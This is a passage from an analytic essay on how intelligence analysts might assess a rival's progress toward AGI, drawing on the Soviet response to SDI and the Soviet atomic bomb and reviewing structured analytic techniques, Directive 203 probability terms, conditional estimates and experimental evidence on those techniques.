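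SDI could also have produced offensive weapons even if it failed as a missile defense. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defense could set a city on fire within minutes. Physicists who briefed the State Department the next year thought lasers would be inefficient at starting fires and much less useful than nuclear weapons. Sakharov agreed that space-to-ground weapons were unpromising. At Reykjavik Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI's purpose was not to attack targets on the ground, but Gorbachev had already written to him that countries judge weapons by their capabilities, not by statements about their mission.

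Research on SDI might also have produced better computers and sensors for other weapons. Sakharov thought such spinoffs might matter more than any unexpected breakthrough in missile defense, and the CIA reported that Soviet officials had similar worries.

The Soviet reaction is hard to interpret because ministries that wanted money and diplomats who wanted to divide NATO might have made much the same effort against SDI without fearing it would work. Lambeth and Lewis took the scale of that effort as strong evidence that Moscow did fear this. But suppose the effort was 90 percent likely if Soviet leaders feared SDI would work and 60 percent likely if they did not. An analyst who had put the chance that they were afraid at 50 percent should then raise it only to 60 percent after seeing the effort. Sagdeev's later judgment allows for both fear and self-interest: "If Americans oversold SDI, we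 Russians overbought it."

### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

Some American writers say SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by starting a technological race the Soviets could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, has long felt that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Lambeth and Lewis thought SDI was pivotal in bringing Moscow back to arms talks in 1985.

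Podvig disagrees. He finds that Soviet military and industrial planners did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985, after Moscow had agreed to resume arms talks, and that Moscow's negotiating positions had barely changed since 1983. He sees SDI as an obstacle to arms cuts because it strengthened the people in Moscow who profited from the arms race. The Soviet response to SDI also cost little extra, since the most expensive projects already existed and most of the others remained on paper.

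Podvig's evidence is strongest on the weapons programs, because Kataev's papers show what the ministries planned and when, and weaker on Gorbachev's motives. Podvig writes that moving money from military to civilian uses did not become a prominent issue in internal discussions until about 1988, but Gorbachev was already worried about the burden of defense in March 1986. After Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the Americans wrongly believed they could exhaust the Soviet economy through an arms race.

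Those remarks are consistent with the modest American claim that SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to want an end to the arms race, but they don't support the stronger claim that he gave in to SDI. At Reykjavik he withdrew his largest concessions because of the program, and the treaty he signed in 1987 did not limit it. No one ever built the defense Reagan described, so the Soviet doubters were right about the technology, which could tempt an analyst to trust doubters in general.

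### American doubts about the Soviet atomic bomb

Those who doubted the Soviet atomic program before its first test were wrong. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks. When Truman learned of the test, he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed something so complicated. His doubt seems to have rested more on contempt for the people involved than on evidence about their project.

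The intelligence agencies' estimates were better, but still too late. The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that officials in the late 1940s thought it "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950 but considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, almost a year before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

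*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the estimate had changed little since 1946, when analysts with very little evidence guessed that the Soviets would have the bomb between 1950 and 1953. A key assumptions check, which asks how well the evidence supports each premise of a judgment, might have exposed how little evidence there was. Instead, according to the National Security Archive, a CIA office repeated the 1953 date in a paper three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, when the Soviets had already had the bomb for more than three weeks.

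The Air Force detected the Soviet test because the government had not relied entirely on the forecast. In 1946 officials had begun planning a system to detect foreign nuclear explosions, and it was running by mid-1949, before anyone expected a foreign test. The precaution was cheap, and it worked even though the estimate was wrong. The government's later response was much more expensive. The test helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for a massive increase in military spending.

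Americans who doubted after Hiroshima that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb were doubting only its ability to copy a weapon that already worked, whereas Velikhov's panel was judging a weapon that nobody had built. Doubting that a rival can copy something proven is usually more dangerous, but two famous cases are too few to show how often either kind of doubt is right.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

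Velikhov and Sagdeev assessed an American program from the weaker side, so their closest counterparts today are the Chinese officials who assess American AI. American analysts can use the Soviet case to understand how a rival may react to American programs, but it is less useful for judging how dangerous a rival's program is.

AI also differs from SDI in that it already works. Analysts can test models, count their users and measure how quickly they improve, whereas Soviet scientists had to judge lasers and software that did not yet exist. The failure of SDI therefore gives little support to people who doubt that AGI is near, because they have to explain why progress in a technology that already works would slow or stop.

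SDI would also have had to defeat thousands of warheads in its first real use, against an enemy who had spent years preparing to beat it. AI can be valuable despite making many mistakes, and its developers can correct them after release. The Soviet reasoning about countermeasures applies better to military uses of AI such as hacking, where the enemy adapts.

The cheapest responses to SDI and AGI also differ. Moscow could threaten American satellites for much less than it would have cost to build its own. Nobody has found a similarly cheap way to neutralize a rival's AGI, unless sabotaging data centers would work. However, companies have repeatedly copied one another's models at low cost. The United States can also slow a rival by restricting its access to chips, while the Soviet Union had no comparable way to slow SDI.

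Sakharov's argument depended on having time to respond. The United States would have needed years to launch hundreds of space stations, and Soviet radars would have detected them. A company, by contrast, could develop AGI inside an ordinary-looking data center. If the system could improve itself, a rival might have only months to respond after learning that it existed, which might be too little time for the fallback that made Sakharov's advice safe.

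## Techniques for stating assumptions about AGI in an assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), an unclassified survey of dangers to the country published in March, has about a page on AI. In it the agencies wrote that keeping its leading position in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage". They called China the most capable competitor and wrote that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The 34-page document does not mention AGI.

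Analysts A and B could both agree with those sentences. A would take "first-mover advantage" to mean lasting power over every other country, and B would take it to mean a few profitable years for American software companies. The term covers whatever a country gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, so the claim is nearly true by definition unless the analyst specifies how large the gain is and how long it lasts.

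The agencies may have had good reasons to leave AGI out. They were writing mainly about the next year, and they give policymakers more information in classified settings. But elsewhere in the document they looked much further ahead, projecting that the missile threat to the United States will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. Their section on quantum computing shows how they could have stated their position on AGI in three sentences. They named the capability that worries them, a quantum computer able to break today's encryption, and wrote that no country had built one and that the timeframe for quantum computing was unclear.

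### A key assumptions check on the assessment

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts structured analytic techniques, which are procedures that make reasoning visible and open to challenge. The most basic is the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer* (CIA, 2009), a standard guide to these techniques, divides the check into four steps. Analysts write down their current judgment, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, challenge each premise, and keep only those the judgment needs. The primer's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, when such a check might have stopped investigators from narrowing their profile of the suspect too early.

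The wording of a question can introduce assumptions before analysts apply any of these techniques. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion volume, warns against questions with an assumption built in, such as whether Taiwan's government will collapse "when China launches rockets". Two common questions about AI have the same fault. "What will China do once it has AGI?" assumes that China will have it, and "Who will win the race to AGI?" assumes that there is a race and that it has a winner.

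Together, the two claims in the threat assessment amount to the judgment that leading in AI gives the United States an important advantage, and that China may take that advantage away by 2030. This judgment needs at least six premises. The table rates the premises as supported, uncertain or unsupported, following a scheme in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*.

| Premise | What supports it | What would break it | Rating |
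|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads in AI | American companies sell the best public models | Chinese models lead most independent tests | Supported for models, uncertain for use |
| A lead lasts long enough to matter | China is short of advanced chips | Chinese companies keep copying advances within months | Uncertain |
| Being first brings something that followers can't get | AI might automate research or disarm an enemy | Both countries take decades to put AI to use | Uncertain |
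| China wants to lead by 2030 | The State Council has set targets for using AI, and laboratory founders want AGI | Internal documents show that Beijing is content to follow | Supported for use, uncertain for AGI |
| China could take the lead by then | Its best open models are only months behind | Huawei still makes a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia | Uncertain |
| The lead can still change hands in 2030 | Slow diffusion and quick copying would keep the contest open | AI takes over AI research before then | Uncertain |

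The last premise, and the easiest to miss, is that the contest will still be open in 2030. If AGI arrived in 2028 and gave the first country to build it a decisive advantage, a Chinese goal for 2030 would not matter. Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion before 2030 is more likely than not, and even Erdil doesn't rule one out, so the agencies were assuming something that well-informed people dispute.

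The fourth step shortens the list. China's wishes affect how great the threat is, but the United States would gain from its lead even if China had no wish to take it. The judgment can't do without the premises about how long a lead lasts, what being first brings and whether the contest will still be open. Those are also the premises that depend most on beliefs about AGI. An analyst who shared B's doubts might rewrite the judgment like this:

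> American companies have the best AI models, and Chinese companies are several months behind. We assume that AI will improve without a sudden acceleration through 2030 and that China can copy most advances within a year. On those assumptions, the American lead is likely to bring commercial gains and early access to new hacking tools, but lasting dominance by either country is very unlikely. If AI takes over most AI research before 2030, both assumptions could fail and a lead of a few months could become permanent. China aims to spread AI through its economy by 2030. We do not know whether its leaders also want to reach AGI first.

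Analyst A would write a different paragraph, but a reader could now see that the two analysts disagree about two assumptions, and could tell in 2030 which of them was mistaken.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, warns that no technique is likely to help once it becomes a box-checking exercise. In a key assumptions check, analysts can list many premises that nobody disputes and still omit an important one they all share, because, as *Key Assumptions Check* points out, people often hold their key assumptions unconsciously. A team of Amodei's admirers might never list "a lead in AI can become permanent", because they regard it as a fact about AI. IrregularChat Wiki's version of the method brings outsiders into the group, which should help if they disagree with the team's assumptions.

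Ratings can also be too cautious to be useful. "Uncertain" appears in every row of the table but covers very different degrees of doubt, so an official would still need to know which premise would change the judgment most if it proved wrong. A single check also becomes outdated. The Defense Intelligence Agency recommends periodic reviews of information so that assumptions are not gradually treated as facts, as seems to have happened with the CIA's estimate of 1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

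### What Directive 203 requires

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for all written work by American intelligence analysts, already requires much of this. Later amendments to the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), require analysts to take annual training in the standards and make the ombuds, who hears complaints about bias and political pressure, more independent.

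Under the directive, analysts must distinguish between intelligence, assumptions and judgments. They should state an assumption explicitly when it is central to an argument or fills an important gap in the information. They should then explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. In an estimate of the Chinese threat, a belief about AGI often meets both conditions for being stated explicitly, because the argument depends on it and it fills a gap that satellite imagery cannot.

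Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, chose the muscular terms "drivers" for key variables and "linchpins" for assumptions about them because many of his colleagues disliked academic language, according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023). In his foreword to the reviewed book, by Richards Heuer, MacEachin criticized analysts for too often fitting new information into the model they already have, when they should use it to test the model's premises. Readers who found in the news about R1 what they already believed about AGI were doing something similar.

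Two other rules in the directive are relevant to AGI. Analysts should weigh alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event would have large consequences. They should also not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. The AI section of the threat assessment falls short of that standard, though agencies may adapt the standards to each document's purpose, and a public summary has less room than a classified study.

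The directive also fixes what words of probability mean. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
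| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale works well for a forecast of AGI itself but badly for the threat estimate. For AGI by 2030, Analyst A's 60 percent is "likely", and B's 5 percent falls on the line between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely". A's threat estimate of 9 percent is "very unlikely", but so are 6 percent and 19 percent, and an official who would act at 10 percent needs to know whether the estimate is above or below that. B's threat estimate of 0.15 percent is below the bottom of the scale. An agency could solve both problems by printing a number beside the term.

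Confidence is separate from likelihood, and the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that AGI is unlikely by 2030" breaks the rule. An analyst could instead write, "AGI is unlikely by 2030. We have low confidence in this judgment because a few companies hold most of the evidence." An official can see from the second sentence that the estimate could change a lot if the companies opened their records.

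According to a National Intelligence University research paper, the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. The current version lists what confidence can rest on, such as the quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject, but still sets no threshold for "high" confidence. That gap would matter more for AGI than for most subjects, because an analyst may have read everything available and still know very little.

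A written standard also can't protect the person who follows it. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet if they want to keep their jobs. If so, analysts are most likely to leave unstated the assumptions that senior officials would dislike. The president has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so an analyst might hesitate to write that a lead in AI will probably fade.

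### Analysis of competing hypotheses

After stating an assumption, analysts still need to test it. When several explanations fit a rival's behavior, one way is to compare them through analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list all the plausible explanations and all the important evidence, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or neutral. Because the aim is to eliminate explanations, they judge each one by the evidence against it. *A Tradecraft Primer* illustrates the method with the March 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, where the competing explanations were that the group behind it was an eccentric cult, a terrorist group, a political movement or a criminal gang.

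The same method suits the dispute over whether China is trying to reach AGI first. Three explanations cover most of what people have argued:

- **Secret race.** Beijing is running a hidden program to build AGI before the United States does.
- **Fast-following.** Beijing supports research on AGI but expects to copy American breakthroughs.
- **Use first.** Beijing wants AI in factories and hospitals and has no real interest in AGI.

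In the table, C means consistent, I inconsistent and N neutral.

| Evidence | Secret race | Fast-following | Use first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The State Council set targets for using AI but none for AGI | C | C | C |
| Founders of leading laboratories want AGI | C | C | C |
| Officials have announced no crash program | C | C | C |
| In 2024 China scattered its new chips among small data centers | I | C | C |
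| Beijing and two ministries backed an institute devoted to general AI | C | C | I |
| The state gives one laboratory 100,000 advanced chips (not observed) | C | N | I |

The evidence in the first three rows is cited constantly, but it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations because its likelihood ratios are close to 1. The scattered chips count against a secret race, and the institute, BIGAI, counts against the view that Beijing cares only about using AI. None of the observed evidence in the table counts against fast-following, which agrees with what Chorzempa says of the Chinese companies. The last row describes something nobody has seen, and it is included to show collectors what to look for.

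But each letter in such a table can rest on an unstated assumption, a complaint that a critic cited by Artner and colleagues makes about the method in general. The row on chips is an example. Scattered chips are inconsistent with a secret race only if AGI requires enormous training runs. Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's head, thinks general AI should need little data, and if he is right, a serious program could run in a modest building. An analyst who believes in scaling would enter an I in that cell without noticing that the rating depends on a theory of AGI.

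The table also leaves out how plausible each explanation was to begin with. Analyst A gave a secret program a 40 percent chance and B gave it 2 percent, so they could agree on every cell and still disagree about the answer. The letters are also crude, since an "I" may mark evidence that is slightly awkward for an explanation or evidence that makes it nearly impossible. The list of explanations may be incomplete too. For example, the city of Beijing may want AGI while the industry ministry wants better factories, and nobody has made them agree. In that case, all three explanations are partly right.

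Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find structured techniques too slow for work on short deadlines, though supporters say that using them early saves editing time later.

### Team A and Team B

Another technique is a Team A/Team B exercise, in which two groups study the same problem from opposing assumptions and write separate assessments. For AGI, one team could start from Analyst A's beliefs, that transformative AI is near and a lead could be decisive, and the other from Analyst B's. Both would get the same intelligence on Chinese chips, models and budgets, and each would have to estimate the threat and name its best evidence.

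After the teams exchange drafts, a third group can sort their disagreements into those about facts, such as how many chips China has, and those about premises, such as whether automated research would make a lead grow. Intelligence officers can try to settle the factual disputes by collecting more information. The disputes about premises go to the reader, along with each team's numerical estimates. This method takes more effort than devil's advocacy, in which one person argues against the prevailing view. But studies cited by Artner and colleagues have found that a devil's advocate who fails to persuade can leave colleagues more confident in their view than before.

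Whoever picks the teams has great influence over the result. If the first team consists of former laboratory researchers and the second of generalists who have read a few articles, the first will win the technical arguments whether or not AGI is near. The teams may also write to win, since a team that has spent two months arguing that a threat is imminent has little reason to mention the weak step in its argument. Officials may quote whichever team they already agreed with.

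An agency could reduce these problems by making each team summarize the other's case as fairly as it can, and by asking all members for their private estimates before and after. The worst outcome would be a compromise that averages the two papers. If one team puts the threat at 9 percent and the other at 0.15 percent, neither team's reasoning supports the average of about 4.6 percent.

### What-if analysis

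Analysts who think an event is improbable often refuse to spend time on it. What-if analysis gets around this by having them suppose that the event has happened and work out how it could have come about. They do not have to agree that it is likely.

Suppose it is January 2029, and a Chinese company has just unveiled an AI that carries out all its research without people. A team working backward from that event might find three different histories. In the first, smugglers and foreign data centers supplied the chips. In the second, spies stole the parameters of an unreleased American model and Chinese engineers improved on it. In the third, the breakthrough came from robots and small models, which Zilan Qian thinks Americans tend to overlook. Each history would have left different traces in 2027 and 2028. Export investigators might have noticed the first and company security teams the second,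 but hardly anyone in Washington would have been looking for the third.

People who expect AGI soon need the opposite exercise. They imagine that it is January 2031 and nobody has built AGI, perhaps because chips ran short or AI never became able to identify worthwhile research questions. The team then asks how the policies of the 2020s look in hindsight. Chip controls that seemed essential in 2026 might have led China to build a complete chip industry by 2031, as Ding fears, without producing any AGI advantage in return. Someone who can't imagine such a scenario is probably more confident that AGI will come soon than the evidence justifies.

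The method's main danger is that a vivid story tends to feel probable. *A Tradecraft Primer* lists this among the common biases, noting that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can imagine it. Analysts who spend an afternoon inventing a Chinese breakthrough may all raise their estimates of one, though they have learned nothing new about China. Teams can guard against this by writing down their estimates first and using the story only to identify things to watch for. Stories of sudden success are also easier to write than stories of slow diffusion, so a series of these exercises could shift a whole office toward Amodei's view.

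### Indicators fixed in advance

Analysts can turn the signs from a what-if exercise into indicators by agreeing in advance what will count as a change. According to *A Tradecraft Primer*, a list of indicators can "depersonalize" arguments, because colleagues can consult what they agreed earlier instead of attacking each other's judgment. The Defense Intelligence Agency recommends indicators because people who follow one subject for years may miss the significance of small changes. Progress in AI consists largely of such changes, and they come very often.

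An indicator is most useful when it tests one particular part of the threat estimate. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Part of the estimate | What to watch | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Who leads research at the main American companies | AI leads most of it | End of 2028 |
| The rival is first | Huawei's output of computing power compared with Nvidia's | 15 percent | End of 2028 |
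| The rival is first | Chips the Chinese state gives to one laboratory | 100,000 advanced chips | Any time |
| The lead is decisive | How far behind the best Chinese open models are at release | More than nine months, three times running | End of 2028 |

Analysts should also write down how much each result would change their views. Analyst B would then see in advance that only results in the first and last rows could persuade B to support costly measures, and that news about Chinese chips alone never could. An office with a limited budget for collecting intelligence could use that knowledge to decide what to collect.

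Indicators mislead when analysts choose them because they are easy to count. Benchmark scores appear every week, while the division of labor inside a laboratory is secret, so the scores get most of the attention. An indicator can also stop tracking what it was meant to measure. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, the measured Chinese lag would shrink even while the true gap widened. A rival who learns what analysts are watching can hide or fake it. As with hidden data centers, not seeing an indicator is weak evidence that it is absent if analysts would probably have missed it.

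People also move the thresholds after seeing the result. An official who dislikes the answer can decide that Huawei's 15 percent doesn't count because the chips are unreliable. That may be true, but if the objection wasn't on the list beforehand, colleagues have good reason to ask why the official is raising it now.

### Assumption-based planning

These methods improve the assessment, but officials must also make plans, which contain assumptions of their own. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes American military doctrine, which defines an assumption as something planners take to be true "in the absence of facts" and calls assumptions necessary for a commander's estimate. Once a plan is under way, however, people may forget which statements were assumptions.

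RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army to deal with that danger. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable, meaning they might stop being true while the plan is in force. For each one, they choose a signpost that would warn of its failure, a shaping action that helps keep it true, and a hedging action that limits the damage if it fails anyway. Unlike Sullivan and Feldman, who start from eight possible worlds and consider what to do in each, planners using this method start from one plan and look for what could make it fail.

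A plan to keep Chinese laboratories a year behind by restricting their access to chips until 2030 depends on at least two assumptions.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can't make advanced chips in large numbers before 2030 | Huawei's output rises sharply | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment | Prepare American networks for attackers who have equally good models |
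| The most important advances in AI come before 2030 | Progress at the leading laboratories slows | None, since Washington can't safely hurry AGI for this purpose | Set a date for reviewing the controls |

The second assumption is a belief about AGI, even if the plan doesn't use the term. If AGI is twenty years away, the controls will have slowed China during years that mattered little. Few supporters of the controls would object to a review in 2029, and a review might make the policy easier for some opponents to accept.

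A shaping action can weaken the assumption it is meant to protect. Washington restricts equipment to keep China from making good chips, but this also gives China a stronger reason to learn how. Planners who list only the intended effect will miss this. They may also hedge against so many failures that the hedges use up the budget, or choose signposts that appear too late. Chip factories take years to build, so a signpost based on finished chips would give much less warning than one based on construction.

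### A conditional estimate that readers can complete

Under Directive 203, analysts should explain how much a judgment depends on an assumption. They can do this with a conditional estimate, which gives a probability for each case and leaves the reader to judge how likely each case is.

Suppose an agency judges that if AGI arrives by 2030, China has a 15 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage by the end of that year. If AGI does not arrive, the chance is 0.5 percent. Both figures are illustrative. The 15 percent combines a 30 percent chance that China is first with a 50 percent chance that its lead is decisive. The 0.5 percent allows for other routes, such as a narrow hacking system good enough to disable American forces. If *p* is a reader's probability that AGI arrives by 2030, the overall risk is:

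*p* × 15% + (1 − *p*) × 0.5%

A reader who puts *p* at 60 percent gets 9 percent from the first part of the formula and 0.2 percent from the second, for a total risk of 9.2 percent. A reader who puts it at 5 percent gets a total of about 1.2 percent. If a measure is worth taking once the risk reaches 5 percent, these two readers should disagree about taking it. The risk reaches that threshold when *p* is about 31 percent. Two officials who put *p* at 40 and 90 percent can therefore agree on the measure without settling their disagreement about timelines, because both estimates are above 31 percent.

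An agency could print the estimate in a form that takes up less than half a page:

> The risk that China gains a decisive advantage over the United States by the end of 2030 is 15 percent if AGI arrives by then and 0.5 percent if it does not. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive tasks. A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that the United States could no longer resist or catch up. To get the overall risk as a percentage, readers can look up their own probability of AGI in the table, or multiply that probability, in percent, by 0.145 and add 0.5.

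| Your probability of AGI by 2030 | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 3.4% |
| 31% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 9.2% |
| 80% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

The agency should state its own probability of AGI as well, since under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments. If its analysts' estimates range from 10 to 50 percent, it can report that the risk is about 2 to 8 percent and that they disagree about whether it exceeds the threshold. The directive requires agencies to tell readers about significant differences of that kind.

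Analyst B could fairly object that the form lets B express doubt that AGI is near, but not doubt that a lead would be decisive, because the 15 percent includes a belief about that without stating it. A second table can state that belief separately while keeping the 30 percent chance that China is first.

| Chance that a Chinese lead would be decisive | Risk if AGI arrives by 2030 | Probability of AGI at which the risk reaches 5% |
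|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | Never |
| 25% | 7.5% | 64% |
| 50% | 15% | 31% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

At B's 10 percent, even certainty that AGI is coming would not justify the measure, so an official who shares B's view of leads does not need to follow the debate over timelines to make this decision.

Someone who already favors the measure can abuse a form like this by choosing a probability of 35 percent and appearing to have calculated the answer. Officials can make that harder by recording their beliefs about AGI before they see the table. Mismatched definitions of AGI cause errors that are harder to notice. If a reader enters 80 percent while picturing AGI as equal to an ordinary office worker, but the analysts wrote "15 percent" while picturing Amodei's country of geniuses, the result of 12.1 percent is meaningless.

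The decimal points also imply more knowledge than anyone has. If the agency's analysts consider any figure from 5 to 30 percent plausible for the risk when AGI arrives, the belief needed to reach the threshold could be anywhere from 15 percent to complete certainty, and the agency should print that range. With a single deadline, AGI in December 2030 and AGI in January 2031 also count as different cases, although the difference would hardly matter to military planners. A reader who expects AGI in 2032 would find almost no risk in the table and might feel reassured, so the agency could print a second pair of figures for 2035.

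## Do the techniques improve judgment?

American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques since 2004. Congress acted after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies adopted most of the techniques with little testing, because they seemed sensible.

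A technique could help officials judge a rival's AI program by making the estimate more accurate or by showing where analysts disagree and why. Understanding a disagreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two analysts could understand each other's assumptions perfectly and still both be wrong about China.

### What RAND found in 63 intelligence papers

Artner and colleagues read 29 CIA assessments posted during two weeks of July 2014 and found that six explicitly used structured techniques. Three of the six used alternative scenarios, and the others used a key assumptions check, a Team A/Team B exercise and a set of indicators. They also found techniques in 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and in 8 of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Only one of the 63 papers was built around a key assumptions check.

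The papers that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. An analyst who makes that assumption about AI has already decided that research will not suddenly accelerate.

RAND did not check the papers' accuracy, however, and a paper can consider more outcomes without being more accurate. A paper that describes four possible futures is more likely to include the one that happens, but its author may still give that future the wrong odds. The analysts also chose whether to use a technique, so the better papers may have come from better analysts, or from subjects that invite speculation. Artner and colleagues offered the pilot only as an illustration of how agencies could evaluate the techniques.

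Older experiments had mixed results. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College reported that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that agencies use them to prepare officials for several futures, not to predict which will happen.

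### An experiment with 50 British analysts

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses more carefully than most techniques. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of the analysts to a half-day of training in the technique and told them to use it. The rest could work however they liked.

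All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was, how common 12 traits were in each, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, and which of those traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent chance that he is a Conda, 31 percent a Dengo, 15 percent a Bango and 8 percent an Acanda.

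| Result | Used the technique | Worked as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 60% | 4% |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

Random guessing would have picked the right tribe 25 percent of the time, so neither group did well. The difference in average error between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

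The second row of the table matters most for estimates about AGI. The technique leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with, and only 3 of the 25 analysts who used it took the tribes' sizes into account. Someone who weighed all 12 traits perfectly but ignored the sizes would have picked the Acanda, the least likely tribe, because the man's traits fit it well and only its small size counts against it. Evidence can fit a secret Chinese AGI program just as well, no matter how implausible the program was beforehand.

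The technique did help in some ways. Analysts who used it were much better at rating which traits were informative, and far more of them tested their conclusions against different assumptions, as their instructions required. But only five followed the rule to count just the evidence against each explanation, and nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. Those tables would have misled an official about how the analyst reached the answer.

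The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. The results are statistically compatible with anything from a drop of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 29 in the share of people who chose the right tribe. Defenders of the technique can also object that real intelligence problems are nothing like this one. Dhami and colleagues answer that real problems are harder, so a technique that fails on a neat puzzle is unlikely to work on them. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because the technique is supposed to help people keep track of a lot of confusing material, and this puzzle contained very little.

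A later experiment with messier evidence, reported in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists. The evidence came from informants of varying reliability and was expressed in words such as "likely". People who used the technique were no more consistent than people who did not. The participants were not analysts. Because the cases had no correct answers, the experiment tested the quality of their reasoning but not its accuracy.

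Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people using the technique tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. An analyst who made that mistake could treat four photographs of the same Chinese data center as four signs of a secret program.

The technique is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In an experiment by MITRE (2004), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, participants' existing beliefs significantly affected how they assessed new evidence. According to Artner and colleagues, the technique reduced this bias only among participants without a professional background in intelligence. A 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith found that it did not reduce the bias at all.

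### Why reviewers disagree

Stephen Coulthart reached a more favorable conclusion in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he judged the evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy to be moderate to strong. Mandel and colleagues quote a 2017 article in which he called the evidence for competing hypotheses "highly credible", and they reject that judgment. They say that nearly all the earlier studies did not measure accuracy, and that many were very small or lacked a proper comparison group.

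The disagreement arises partly because Coulthart wrote before the experiments with the British analysts and the Canadian graduates. But one of his own findings also counts against the technique. He concluded that weighing evidence well seems to matter more than looking for evidence against explanations, which is the technique's central idea.

Brainstorming and devil's advocacy have better support, with qualifications. Coulthart found that meeting face to face makes people less creative, and an experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. Analysts looking for hidden assumptions about AGI would therefore do better to list them alone before comparing lists. Coulthart also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which favors devil's advocacy, but Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy failed to make people reconsider. Both can be true if people respond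 to a colleague who sincerely disagrees but discount one who was assigned to disagree. In that case, an office of people who expect AGI by 2030 would learn more from hiring someone like Narayanan than from asking one of its own staff to argue his position.

Many analysts don't use the techniques. A third of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one American agency said they had never used them. He found no significant link between time pressure and use, although analysts often say the techniques take too long. Training and belief in the techniques' value made more difference.

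In a broad 2018 critique, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock warned that structured techniques can make judgments less consistent. Each step leaves something for the analyst to interpret, such as what "consistent with" means, so two people can follow the same instructions and produce different tables. Dhami and colleagues think their results support this warning.

### Correcting and averaging the numbers

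An agency can also try to improve estimates after analysts have made them. The British analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 100 percent, and Mandel and colleagues corrected this obvious error first. Suppose an analyst gives a 40 percent chance that China is running a secret race to AGI, 60 percent that it is fast-following and 50 percent that it only wants to use AI, for a total of 150 percent. The correction subtracts the same amount from each figure so that they add up to 100, which gives about 23, 43 and 33 percent.

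This correction alone cut the British analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected estimates cut the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three estimates, so an office would not need 50 analysts to benefit.

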